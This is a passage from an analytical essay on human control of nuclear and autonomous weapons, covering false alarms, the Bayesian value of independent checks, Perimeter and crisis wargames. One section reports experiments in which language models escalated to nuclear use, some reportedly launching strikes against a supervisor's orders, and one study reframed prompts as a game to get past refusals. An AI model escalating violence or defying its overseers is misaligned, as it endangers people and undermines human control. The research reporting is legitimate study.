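- **2:49.** The duty officer raises the conference to a higher level, which brings in more senior people.
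- **2:51.** The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off.
- **2:57.** The conference ends.

Cross-checking exposed the error within three minutes, but people took another half hour to act fully on the result. By 2:49 every command post believed that the data were wrong. One display had shown 220 missiles as having already hit the United States. The officers kept following their checklists, which did not cover a display that nobody trusted. When the fault recurred on 6 June, bomber crews started their engines again, although NORAD had been trying to reproduce the error.

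Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured President Carter that "human safeguards" left no chance that a false warning would lead to irreversible action. The political scientist Scott Sagan doubts this. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, officers might have launched bombers or done worse if the alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis.

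### The arithmetic of a second look

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a check is worth. Suppose that the chance of an attack at a given moment is 1 in 1,000, and that a sensor detects 99% of attacks but also sounds an alarm 1% of the time when there is none. Then

P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 9%.

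Of 100,000 such moments, 100 include an attack, and these set off 99 alarms. The other 99,900 set off 999 false alarms, so only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real.

A second sensor of the same quality, with independent errors, then checks each of those alarms. It confirms about 98 of the 99 real ones and 10 of the 999 false ones, so when both sensors raise an alarm, the chance of attack is about 91%. If the second sensor detects nothing, the chance returns to its starting value of about 0.1%. An officer who waits for the second reading therefore learns a great deal from either result.

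How much a second check helps depends on how independent it is of the first. If both checks use the same satellite, or the same model interprets both sets of data, whatever caused a false alarm in the first will often cause one in the second. The table keeps the other figures the same and varies only the chance that the second check repeats a false alarm.

| Chance that the second check repeats a false alarm | Chance of attack after a second alarm | Chance of attack after a negative check |
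|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 91% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 10% | 1% |

This may be why Petrov's 28 or 29 levels of checks gave so little assurance that the alert was real. If the checks had been independent, passing them all would have been overwhelming evidence, but the same reflection can pass every test in a series run on one satellite's signal. In June 1980 the screens at several American command centres likewise repeated one computer's error. A person can't provide an independent check either if they can consult only the output they are supposed to check. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* describes a scenario in which an AI system's assessment of the situation replaces the missile count. A call to NORAD might then not establish whether the assessment was right, because NORAD might not know how the system had reached it.

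Both countries responded to their false alarms by making their checks more independent. The Soviet Union apparently assigned a satellite in a different orbit to watch the same missile fields from another angle, so that sunlight could not interfere with both views at once. NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

Even separate sensors can give the same wrong answer when the missile is real but harmless. RAND warns that an American conventional weapon built from a converted intercontinental missile could look like a nuclear launch to both satellites and radars. In January 1995 a Russian radar correctly detected a large research rocket rising from Norway, and the system apparently raised an alarm. More sensors would have confirmed the rocket. The operators probably needed Norway's advance notice of the launch, which seems never to have reached them.

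The starting probability matters as much as the sensor. If leaders in a severe crisis put the chance of attack at 1 in 10, a single alarm raises it to 92%, well past the 60% threshold in the first example of Ellsberg's model. Petrov and the American officers had one reason to doubt their alarms, because they could assume that an attack out of nowhere was unlikely. Officers in a crisis would not have that reason, and would depend more on an independent check.

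Military commands also choose how many false alarms to accept. The Nautilus Institute (2026) describes a US Strategic Command instruction that, for regional warning, permits a risk of false warnings to gain more time to alert forces. If such a trade raised the false alarm rate in the example from 1% to 5%, the chance that a single alarm signaled a real attack would be only 2%.

### Why attack warning is hard to learn from data

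A machine-learning system learns to recognise something from examples. No military has examples of a large nuclear missile attack, so, as Horowitz points out, developers would have to train a warning algorithm on simulated ones. The algorithm would then learn what its designers think an attack looks like. Missile tests and space launches supply real data on individual rockets, but not on hundreds launched together by an enemy trying to hide or confuse the signal.

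The operators of a warning system can measure its false alarm rate in peacetime, though rare coincidences such as the alignment of 1983 may take years to appear. Forden and colleagues observe that by 2000 Russia had over 15 years of records of the natural events that can mislead its satellites. But operators cannot measure how often a system would detect a real attack, so the 99% detection rate in the Bayes example would, in practice, be an estimate from tests and simulations.

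*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019) describes machine-learning systems as brittle, meaning that they can fail badly in conditions slightly different from those they were trained in. Models have improved greatly since then, but they still have no recordings of a nuclear attack to learn from.

An opponent can also deceive the system by hacking it or feeding its sensors a false signal. This undermines the arithmetic, because errors caused on purpose need not be rare or independent. Deception can work against people too. After the 1980 alarms, a Senate inquiry raised the concern that an enemy might inject stray data to confuse the command centres. After repeated false alarms, officers could learn to dismiss a real one.

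### Whether the record flatters people

Petrov is famous because he was right, so a sceptic can object that the example was selected for its outcome. A more serious problem is that every alarm of a nuclear attack so far has been false. No officer has had the chance to dismiss a real attack, and one who called every alarm false without checking would have a perfect record.

Petrov's account suggests that the outcome depended on who was on duty. He was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed that his colleagues, trained to obey orders, would have passed the alarm on as real. The army reprimanded him for mistakes in the logbook, which did little to encourage other officers to question an alarm.

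Less famous cases answer part of this objection. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that all but one recognised the error and did not comply. This is a better test than a case that depends on one person, because many people faced the same false order at once, but it also shows that a unit could get it wrong. American centres held more than 3,000 conferences about missile signals in 1979 and 1980, nearly all of them routine.

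In these cases, people reached the right answer by comparing the warning with data from other sensors, with what an attack should look like, and with the political situation. Their reasoning is better evidence for the premise than the number of correct calls, because it could also lead someone to believe a real alarm.

### False alarms that people caused

People make many of the errors that others have to catch. In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode while showing the system to a visiting party official. He had not told headquarters, and the General Staff received an alarm of a missile attack from China. In March 1979 a Soviet radar unit processed an American missile path meant for calibration as a real one. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, attributed the American system's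 shortcomings partly to poor management. Human error also caused the launch of the Indian missile that landed in Pakistan in 2022.

Removing people from the decision to fire would have prevented none of these mistakes. People would still build, test, maintain and demonstrate the machines, and the machines would act on those people's errors. In the 1978 case, other people at the early-warning army's command centre caught the mistake and called off the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. The premise requires only that somebody who did not make the error can stop it. A stronger objection is that the person checking may add an error, either by deferring to the machine out of automation bias or by misjudging a target in a hurry, as crews who shot down airliners have done.

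### Whether a better machine would still need a person

Software may eventually make fewer mistakes than any officer. Horowitz expects periods, which he calls "trust gaps", when a system is more reliable than people believe. A person who overrules such a system will often replace a right answer with a wrong one.

But a checker can be useful even if it is less accurate than the machine. Suppose engineers cut the false alarm rate in the Bayes example tenfold, to 0.1%. Because attacks are so rare, half of all alarms would still be false. Now add an officer who is much less accurate than the machine, correctly recognising only 90% of real alarms and 90% of false ones. If the officer's errors are independent of the machine's, the chance of an attack is 90% when the officer confirms an alarm and 10% when the officer rejects it.

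A second machine with different sensors and software could provide the same benefit, so the arithmetic is a reason to add an independent check, which need not be a person. People have an advantage when the useful evidence is something the system was not designed to consider. Petrov's computer tested whether a light looked like a missile, while Petrov also considered why the United States would start a war with only five missiles. Engineers could program the next system to consider that question, but only if they thought of it beforehand.

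The officer in this example also rejects one real alarm in ten. A government can tolerate that mistake if its forces can survive an attack, because it can still retaliate. But a government that relies on launch on warning might lose its missiles on the ground, so it has a reason to remove the officer or discourage doubt.

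## Third premise: people are more restrained than machines

Petrov had to decide whether an attack was real. The third premise is about what people do once they believe a threat is real. It is that a person will choose force less often than software would with the same facts and time. The best test would put people and machines in the same crisis and compare their choices, but few researchers have done this. Most have studied either people or language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

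### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study, reports the best-known experiment with language models. The models led two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with 329 turns in all. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. The crises included a test of an alliance, a race for rare minerals and a fear of imminent nuclear attack.

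Each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action. The action did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities, with diplomatic protest, conventional war and tactical nuclear strikes in between. Neither model saw the other's choice until both had moved. To represent accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more violent one.

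The games were very violent:

- Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%.
- All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into it.
- No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the menu, even when it was losing. The mildest action that any of them took was to return forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 7% of choices.
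- After a model chose an action at or above the level of a tactical strike, its opponent de-escalated in only 4 of 28 cases.

The 95% figure is a share of games, not of decisions, and Payne's count of tactical use includes everything above a certain rung of the ladder, even two higher rungs that are only threats to destroy cities. An average game had about 16 turns and about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one (1 − 0.98³¹). With a 10% chance, 96% would. Payne's 28 cases leave out choices on the last turn of a game, but even if both models had chosen such an action on every last turn, the total would be only about 11% of all decisions, so the models usually chose something else. But a real crisis also involves many decisions, so a low rate for each one is not very reassuring.

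### What the rules rewarded

Payne's rules gave the models strong reasons to escalate. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that made a concession therefore lost territory, and it earned nothing for avoiding war. An all-out nuclear attack led to mutual destruction only if both sides launched in the same turn.

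In the imminent-attack scenario, both leaders were briefed that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate" and that failure to pre-empt meant certain destruction. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. In Ellsberg's model, the briefing puts q, the probability of attack, close to 1 and makes striking first much better than being struck, so a calculating human who believed the briefing would also strike.

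Two analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, got a different result with another game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), AI players set their own goals and wrote their own moves in a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, and they avoided it again after the analysts gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

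League and Dawson suspect that the goals in a game cause the escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the texts from which models learn. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and changed both the goals and the menu from Payne's design, so their games cannot settle the question. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model and scenario, varying the goals and the menu separately.

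### One model in three experiments

Two larger experiments from 2026 help show how much the setting matters, because both included GPT-5.2, one of Payne's models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise real states and collected 380,560 answers. About half of the 151 basic scenarios concerned escalation. In one of these, an enemy has destroyed half of a state's nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes. The model could recommend not escalating, or it could recommend threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. The researchers did not score the answers or tell the models to win.

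Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. They recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this variation between states may reflect real doctrine, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

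Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, used a much harsher test. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed state on the last move of a contest against an opponent that could not retaliate. In the instructions, Touchent told the models that their leaders expected to win and made no mention of civilians or morality. Touchent ran each combination of model, scenario and language 30 times. Several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game. This removed one form of restraint, refusal, before the test began.

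| Experiment | Incentives | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advice to a real state, with no score | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | More forceful actions gain territory | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, and the side behind at the deadline loses | 100% of games |
| Touchent | A launch guarantees victory, and the enemy cannot retaliate | 93% to 100% of answers |

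Payne's figures are shares of games and use the broad count, which includes some threats, so the rows are not directly comparable. Payne also used different crises for the games with deadlines, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference between the middle rows. But the range is too wide for GPT-5.2 to have a single measurable level of restraint.

Small changes also had large effects. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning Touchent's contest, it launched in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, and for 24% of the questions the answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. Such a model could advise a leader to make a nuclear threat one time and to do something milder the next.

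### Models and experts in the same game

None of these three experiments included human players, so none can show that people would have been more restrained. The same is true of the study that started this line of research, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), in which five models ran nations over 14 simulated days, with 27 possible actions. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, though peaceful actions were more common and nuclear attacks were rare. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models in 2025. Models designed to reason at greater length were no safer, and some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

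*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) directly compared national security experts with language models by giving both the same two-move crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. They differed systematically on the rest, and the models could be more aggressive than the experts. How aggressive they were depended on the model and on whether the researchers asked it to simulate a discussion within the team or just state the team's moves. The game had no nuclear options and used models that are now several generations old. The study gives the premise some support, but only for conventional force.

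### What the simulations show about military systems

A language model that plays a president has little in common with the software in a loitering munition. The munition's software compares sensor data with a description of a target and attacks if they match. It doesn't consider credibility, deadlines or what the enemy will do next. It is restrained only by conditions that people set in advance, such as the area it may search and the types of target it may hit. Payne's results are therefore almost no evidence of whether such a weapon would escalate a crisis. The premise is true of the munition in a simpler sense, because a pilot can see that a crisis has changed and hold fire, while the munition will attack anything that meets its conditions.

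The simulations are more relevant to software that advises commanders. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but militaries already use such models to support decisions. A person who relies on one is still in the loop, but could give its escalatory advice too much weight because of automation bias. Human control then restrains escalation only if the person is prepared to reject the advice. Testing this would require games in which people decide with and without a model's help.

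### People with a cyber weapon

Wargames with human players show that people do not always hold back either. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a nuclear crisis game with 580 players that varied what they knew about cyber weapons. Some groups held an exploit, a way to attack the enemy's nuclear command network through a hidden flaw, while others learned that their own network was vulnerable. Schneider told the news site The Record that such games usually have groups of four to six people, who play a head of state and ministers and argue about what to do.

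Groups that feared for their own networks did not rush to use nuclear weapons first, even though fear of losing control of one's weapons is a classic reason to strike first. This supports the premise. Confidence was more dangerous than fear, because the exploit encouraged groups to plan more aggressive counterforce campaigns.

The game does not show whether people are more restrained than Payne's models, because the people and the models faced different crises under different rules. Real leaders may also be less ready to attack than players in a wargame, where nobody dies. League and Dawson observe that games push players towards action much more than reality does.

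History seems to offer stronger evidence of restraint, since no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Many scholars credit a nuclear taboo, a moral norm against use that goes beyond fear of retaliation. But Payne raises the possibility of survivorship bias, because people can study only the crises that ended without nuclear war. There have been few serious ones, and some of those ended well partly by luck.

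### The submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo, surfaced at night near Cuba because its batteries were exhausted. The National Security Archive (2022) has published the recollections of Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, who was on board. Arkhipov described searchlights, depth charges, more than 300 rounds of cannon fire and American aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres overhead. When the captain, Valentin Savitsky, came up to the conning tower, the lights blinded him and he could not understand what was happening.

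According to Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, Savitsky thought war had begun. He ordered an urgent dive and called for the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the torpedo order never reached the officer in charge of the weapon.

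The details are uncertain. Ketov was not on board, and Arkhipov, in his own account, mentioned neither a nuclear order nor his part in stopping it. He said only that a captain in that position could have dived and concluded that he was at war. Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept unit, placed the outburst before B-59 surfaced. In his version, published in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Savitsky shouted "We will die, but we will sink them all", then consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer and decided to surface.

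In both versions, Savitsky came close to using the torpedo and Arkhipov helped to stop him, so people were the source of both the danger and the restraint. Savitsky's reaction gives little reason to trust human judgement under stress, and the outcome might have been different if Arkhipov had sailed on another submarine.

### Fear, conscience and accountability

People usually explain human restraint as fear of nuclear war. Payne suggests that the taboo may depend partly on fear and on images of Hiroshima, and that models which reason about nuclear war abstractly may not fully inherit it. In Ellsberg's model, however, fear of the consequences of nuclear war makes a leader more cautious by lowering F, the value of striking first, while fear that the enemy is about to attack makes the same leader more dangerous by raising q. Savitsky's fear nearly made him fire. Software has no life to protect,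 so a commander can accept the loss of a drone and order it to hold fire until the enemy has clearly attacked, which is harder to ask of a pilot.

Conscience is a better candidate, because a person can refuse to kill even when killing would be safe and useful. Touchent's results suggest that moral considerations may matter in models too. In the English runs where Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its reasoning used moral terms and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. This is only a correlation, but it weakens the claim that restraint must come from a person. Developers can also train models to show restraint. When GPT-5.2 played itself in one of Payne's games without a deadline, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. But it crossed Payne's nuclear threshold in every game with a deadline. Developers would need to know how well such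 training works in a crisis unlike any of their tests.

Accountability can also restrain leaders in a way it can't restrain software, since a leader who starts a disastrous war may lose office or be killed in it. But voters, generals and allies can punish a leader for backing down too, and a leader who expects this may prefer a risky strike. People also get angry and tired. In RAND's wargame, human players sank a crewed submarine even though no machine was rushing them. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that new technologies can make decision-makers overconfident and lead them to take more risks in a crisis, which fits what Schneider and colleagues found.

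These replies defeat the claim that any person will be more restrained than any machine, but a narrower claim about groups of people still holds. Officers differ in temperament and in what they notice, so one can stop another, as Arkhipov did. League and Dawson point out that a language model has the same biases in every copy and on every run. Suppose one officer in ten would fire under severe strain. If two officers had to agree and judged independently, the chance that both would fire would be 1 in 100. A second copy of the same model would provide much less protection, just as a second check of the same satellite's data adds little to the first. Two officers also lose this advantage if the junior one always defers. The restraint that people provide therefore depends on how many must agree and whether each is free to refuse.

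## Fourth premise: human decisions can be read by the other side

Restraint calms a rival only if the rival can recognise it. A government under attack must work out what the attacker wants, and one of its best clues is who chose the target. According to the fourth premise, that clue is much weaker when software made the choice.

### Order, error or interference

Suppose that a bomb destroys a coastal radar. If a piloted aircraft dropped it, then somebody planned the mission, a commander approved it and a pilot carried it out. Any of them could have objected, so the strike is good evidence that the attacking military wanted to destroy that radar. If an autonomous weapon did it, the victim has at least four explanations to consider:

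- **A specific order.** A commander sent the weapon to destroy this radar.
- **A general order.** A commander sent it to destroy any radar in a large area, and the software picked this one. Perhaps nobody on the attacking side knew that the victim also used it to watch for nuclear missiles.
- **An error.** The software mistook the radar for something else, or the weapon strayed.
- **Interference.** Somebody hacked the weapon or fed it false data. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, warn that an outsider could hack an automated nuclear system to start a war between two enemies. Keeping a system off the internet is not a complete defence, as the Stuxnet attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility showed.

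The right response differs in each case, but the wreckage may look the same. The weapon's records might show which case occurred, but the attacker holds them, and releasing them would show a rival how the weapon works.

Some invented figures show how much the ambiguity matters. Suppose the victim previously thought its rival was equally likely to be preparing a first strike or trying to avoid one. On a given day, the chance that the rival orders an attack on the radar is 30% if it is preparing a first strike and 2% if it is trying to avoid one. Errors and interference add 1 percentage point to both figures if a person must approve each attack, and 10 points if the weapons are autonomous.

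| Rival's weapons | Chance of a strike if the rival is preparing to attack first | Chance of a strike if it is trying to avoid war | Chance, after a strike, that it is preparing to attack first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack | 31% | 3% | 91% |
| Autonomous | 40% | 12% | 77% |

An autonomous strike is weaker evidence of hostility because it has more innocent explanations. But the danger is still 77%, above the 60% threshold for pre-emption in the first example of Ellsberg's model, and a rival that wants peace now causes such an alarm four times as often. If the victim doesn't know that the weapon was autonomous, it will overestimate the danger at 91%.

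The example assumes that autonomous weapons go wrong more often than people do. If engineers cut the added risk to 1 point, the two rows would be identical, so the fourth premise partly depends on the second. But a general order would be hard to interpret even if the weapon worked perfectly, because the commander who gave it never considered the target the software picked.

Human decisions can mislead a rival too. If Savitsky had fired B-59's nuclear torpedo in 1962, Washington would probably have assumed Moscow ordered it, although nobody there had. A person's choice is good evidence of a government's intentions only if the government controls that person.

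### Deniability

A government that ordered an attack can call it a malfunction. Guilty and innocent governments can both say this without giving up much, so the victim learns almost nothing from it. To be believed, an innocent government would have to do something that a guilty one would avoid, such as grounding all its weapons of that type in the middle of a crisis or handing over their records.

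Deniability helps stability in one way, by letting a victim who does not want to fight pretend to believe the attacker's excuse. But the same excuse makes attacking less risky. Requiring a person to approve each target makes it harder to blame a malfunction, though the attacker could still blame a rogue officer or an outdated map. The requirement helps only if the victim believes that a person approved the strike.

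Deterrence depends on interpreting signals as well as sending them, and RAND expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting them, especially signals of de-escalation. A captain who sees an enemy ship turn away may guess that its crew wants to end the confrontation, but software could easily miss that signal.

### Why giving up control can make a threat credible

A rival that can read a government's intentions can also read its reluctance. When two leaders know that a nuclear war would destroy both their countries, and that each of them personally decides whether to start one, neither has much reason to believe the other's nuclear threats. Schelling's solution was to give up some of that choice. In a passage quoted in the introduction to *Untied Hands* (Reiter, 2025), he advised leaving "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion" in carrying out a threat.

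The standard illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose a driver scores 10 for winning, −10 for losing, 0 if both swerve, and −1,000 for a crash. Let p be the probability that the other driver goes straight. Going straight then scores 10(1 − p) − 1,000p on average, and swerving scores −10p. Going straight is better only if p is below 1%.

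A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window raises p to 100%, so the other driver should swerve. This works only if the other driver sees it happen in time to swerve. If both drivers do it at once, they crash.

A government need not go that far, because on these figures any risk above 1% is enough to make the other side give way. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance", and explained it with two mountain climbers tied together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But if one moves closer to the edge, both are more likely to fall, and the other may give in to reduce the danger. A government can create a similar risk by putting its missiles on hair-trigger alert or delegating authority to launch them. Both sides face the same risk, so the side willing to tolerate more of it has the advantage.

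Schwartz and Horowitz point out that these methods still leave the launch decision to a person, who may refuse. Designers would have to program any such reluctance into a machine. A government might therefore want to create the uncertainty that human control is supposed to remove from a crisis.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system that could have taken this last decision away from people. It was meant to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed the country's leaders. Perimeter is also known as Dead Hand, although some writers reserve that name for an automatic trigger that may never have existed.

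The American nuclear analyst Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system to describe an almost fully automatic process:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a radio station near Moscow a message that contains part of the codes for unlocking the missiles. The station can now act independently, with a small team present to carry out some mechanical procedures.
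2. Electronic devices monitor the link to the General Staff and check for nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If the link breaks and the devices detect explosions, the equipment composes a launch order and transmits it through a buried antenna to command rockets as far as 600 miles away.
4. The command rockets launch themselves and fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order.
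5. The nuclear missiles launch without any action by their crews.

On 13 November 1984, US intelligence tracked a test of the system. A command rocket launched from Kapustin Yar relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a target area in Kamchatka. The test is strong evidence that the rockets could pass on an order, but much weaker evidence that sensors could have issued one without a human decision.

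In other accounts, a person remains in that position. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a book chapter on Russian forces, lists three conditions for retaliating without a direct order from the supreme commander. The command system must confirm that it has lost contact with the commander, sensors must record nuclear explosions on national territory, and the commander must have given permission beforehand. People at a command centre can then launch the rockets. Under an earlier plan, Perimeter would have launched them automatically if nobody sent an order to stop within a set time. The chapter concludes that the Soviet Union apparently never deployed this version because planners feared they might be unable to stop it.

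Former Soviet officials disagreed about the automatic trigger when American researchers interviewed them in the early 1990s. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, published their accounts:

- Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said in 1992 that the system existed and would respond to light, radioactivity and pressure. It was switched off and would be activated only in a crisis.
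- Andrian Danilevich, a former General Staff officer, said that the military had considered an automatic system but rejected it because it could cause an accidental nuclear war.
- Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, said that he and his staff had designed the sensor trigger and that two senior officials had approved it. Marshal Akhromeev then rejected it on the advice of Korobushin.

If Surikov was right, the officer who told the Americans that the automatic trigger existed had advised against building it. But several interviewees thought the Soviet Union had deployed it, according to *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009).

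Blair and Korobushin agree that people have to switch the system on, but they disagree about whether anybody could still refuse after that. Russia probably still has command rockets, since the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists three Sirena-M missiles, deployed in 2022, that carry a command and control module instead of a warhead. The United States long dealt with the same problem by giving commanders authority in advance. According to Blair, they could order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

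Perimeter was a poor example of deterring a rival by visibly giving up control, because the Soviet Union kept it secret, and a threat cannot influence a rival who doesn't know about it. The rejected automatic plan might have reduced the pressure to launch on warning. A leader who received a doubtful alarm could have switched Perimeter on and waited, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. If the alarm was false, the leader could have cancelled it, but a failed cancellation could have started a war.

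### How British respondents judged an automated threat

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain to find out whether an automated threat would frighten people more than an ordinary one. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin publicly warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there, but did not mention nuclear weapons.

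Respondents then read a second version, in which Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO crossed this line. One group read that Putin kept control over the launch, and the other read that artificial intelligence would launch automatically when Russia's early-warning systems detected the missiles or aircraft. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order.

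The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the public, each of whom read one of the two variants. The second, in February 2024, surveyed about 1,060 and was a harder test because the researchers removed the statements that a computer, or Putin, would make the final decision. In October 2024 they used this milder wording with 117 Members of Parliament, who read both variants in random order.

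Explicit nuclear threats were more believable and more effective than the vague warning among both the public and MPs. In the first study, the share of respondents who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing it fell from 54% to 45%. The next table compares the two explicit threats to show the effect of automation.

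| Study | Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Willingness to cross the line | Perceived risk of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | 12.3 points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Higher | Lower, but not significantly | Higher |
| 117 MPs | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | Lower: support fell by about 9 points | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

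These results are inconsistent. Schwartz and Horowitz expected automation to make people back down by making the threat more believable, and the first study found both effects. In the second study, the public found the automated threat more believable but was not significantly more willing to back down. The MPs were more willing to back down but did not find the threat more believable.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when nobody could bargain with the machine, or may have thought that an automated threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them. The effect on MPs was also small, at 0.18 points on a seven-point scale of opposition to crossing the line.

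In the scenario, respondents learned from trusted sources that Putin had given the order, and those in the automated group learned that the system was on. A rival in a real crisis could not easily tell whether the system was on or whether somebody had kept a way to override it. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that such doubts could make the threat less effective.

Even so, the experiments suggest a reason to remove human control that is unrelated to speed. A government trying to keep captured territory might deter other countries from intervening by announcing that a machine will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In the first study, explicit nuclear threats provoked a backlash, increasing public support for military spending and reducing support for nuclear disarmament, but automation did not significantly add to it. The threatening government would also benefit immediately, while its rival's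 new weapons could take years to arrive.

The public's fear of accidents could discourage a cautious government from automating. But the same fear would make the threat of automation more useful to a reckless government, because the threat works by making people afraid that events will get out of hand. If two reckless governments faced each other, both might give up human control over their weapons.

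### Whether leaders really tie their hands

Reiter replies that governments see the danger in this strategy and avoid it. A leader whose hands are tied may have to fight the wrong war, and with nuclear weapons that mistake could be so disastrous that leaders prefer to make a less credible threat and keep a way out. To show resolve, they are more likely to make a sacrifice in advance, which makes the threat more credible but still lets them choose whether to fight. Reiter accepts that leaders sometimes tie their hands, but argues that they do so rarely and as loosely as they can. In Reiter's view, Perimeter never gave computers the ability to start a nuclear war.

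Danilevich's account of Soviet policy supports this. In the interview that Hines and colleagues published, he said Moscow had loudly promised to answer even one American nuclear weapon with its full nuclear force. In reality, Soviet leaders would have met to discuss what to do. They wanted Washington to think retaliation was automatic, but did not want it to be. Such bluffing avoids the worst risk of automation but still makes a government's intentions harder to read.

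Reiter also finds that inadvertent escalation to war has almost never happened since 1945, and judges the Cuban missile crisis much less dangerous than most people believe. The absence of such wars is weaker evidence than it seems. If each of 20 serious crises had carried an independent 2% risk of war, there would have been a 67% chance of no war (0.98²⁰). A 2% risk is twice the risk that makes a driver swerve in the example above. Reiter's study of what leaders said and did is better evidence, because it bears directly on whether they meant to create such risks. It is less informative about risks that leaders did not know about, such as Savitsky's order to prepare a nuclear torpedo.

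Players in RAND's wargame were more willing to give up control. RAND reports that they changed the autonomy settings on their weapons to signal resolve and commitment. This committed them only weakly, since a crew can switch a ship's missile defences back to manual control, and the signal had no obvious effect on China. But their choice suggests that governments might be less careful about automating conventional weapons than nuclear ones.

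Reiter's argument is also about governments that give up control to make a threat credible. A military that automates because it fears losing a fast war has a different motive and might accept the loss of control.

### When the weapon has no crew

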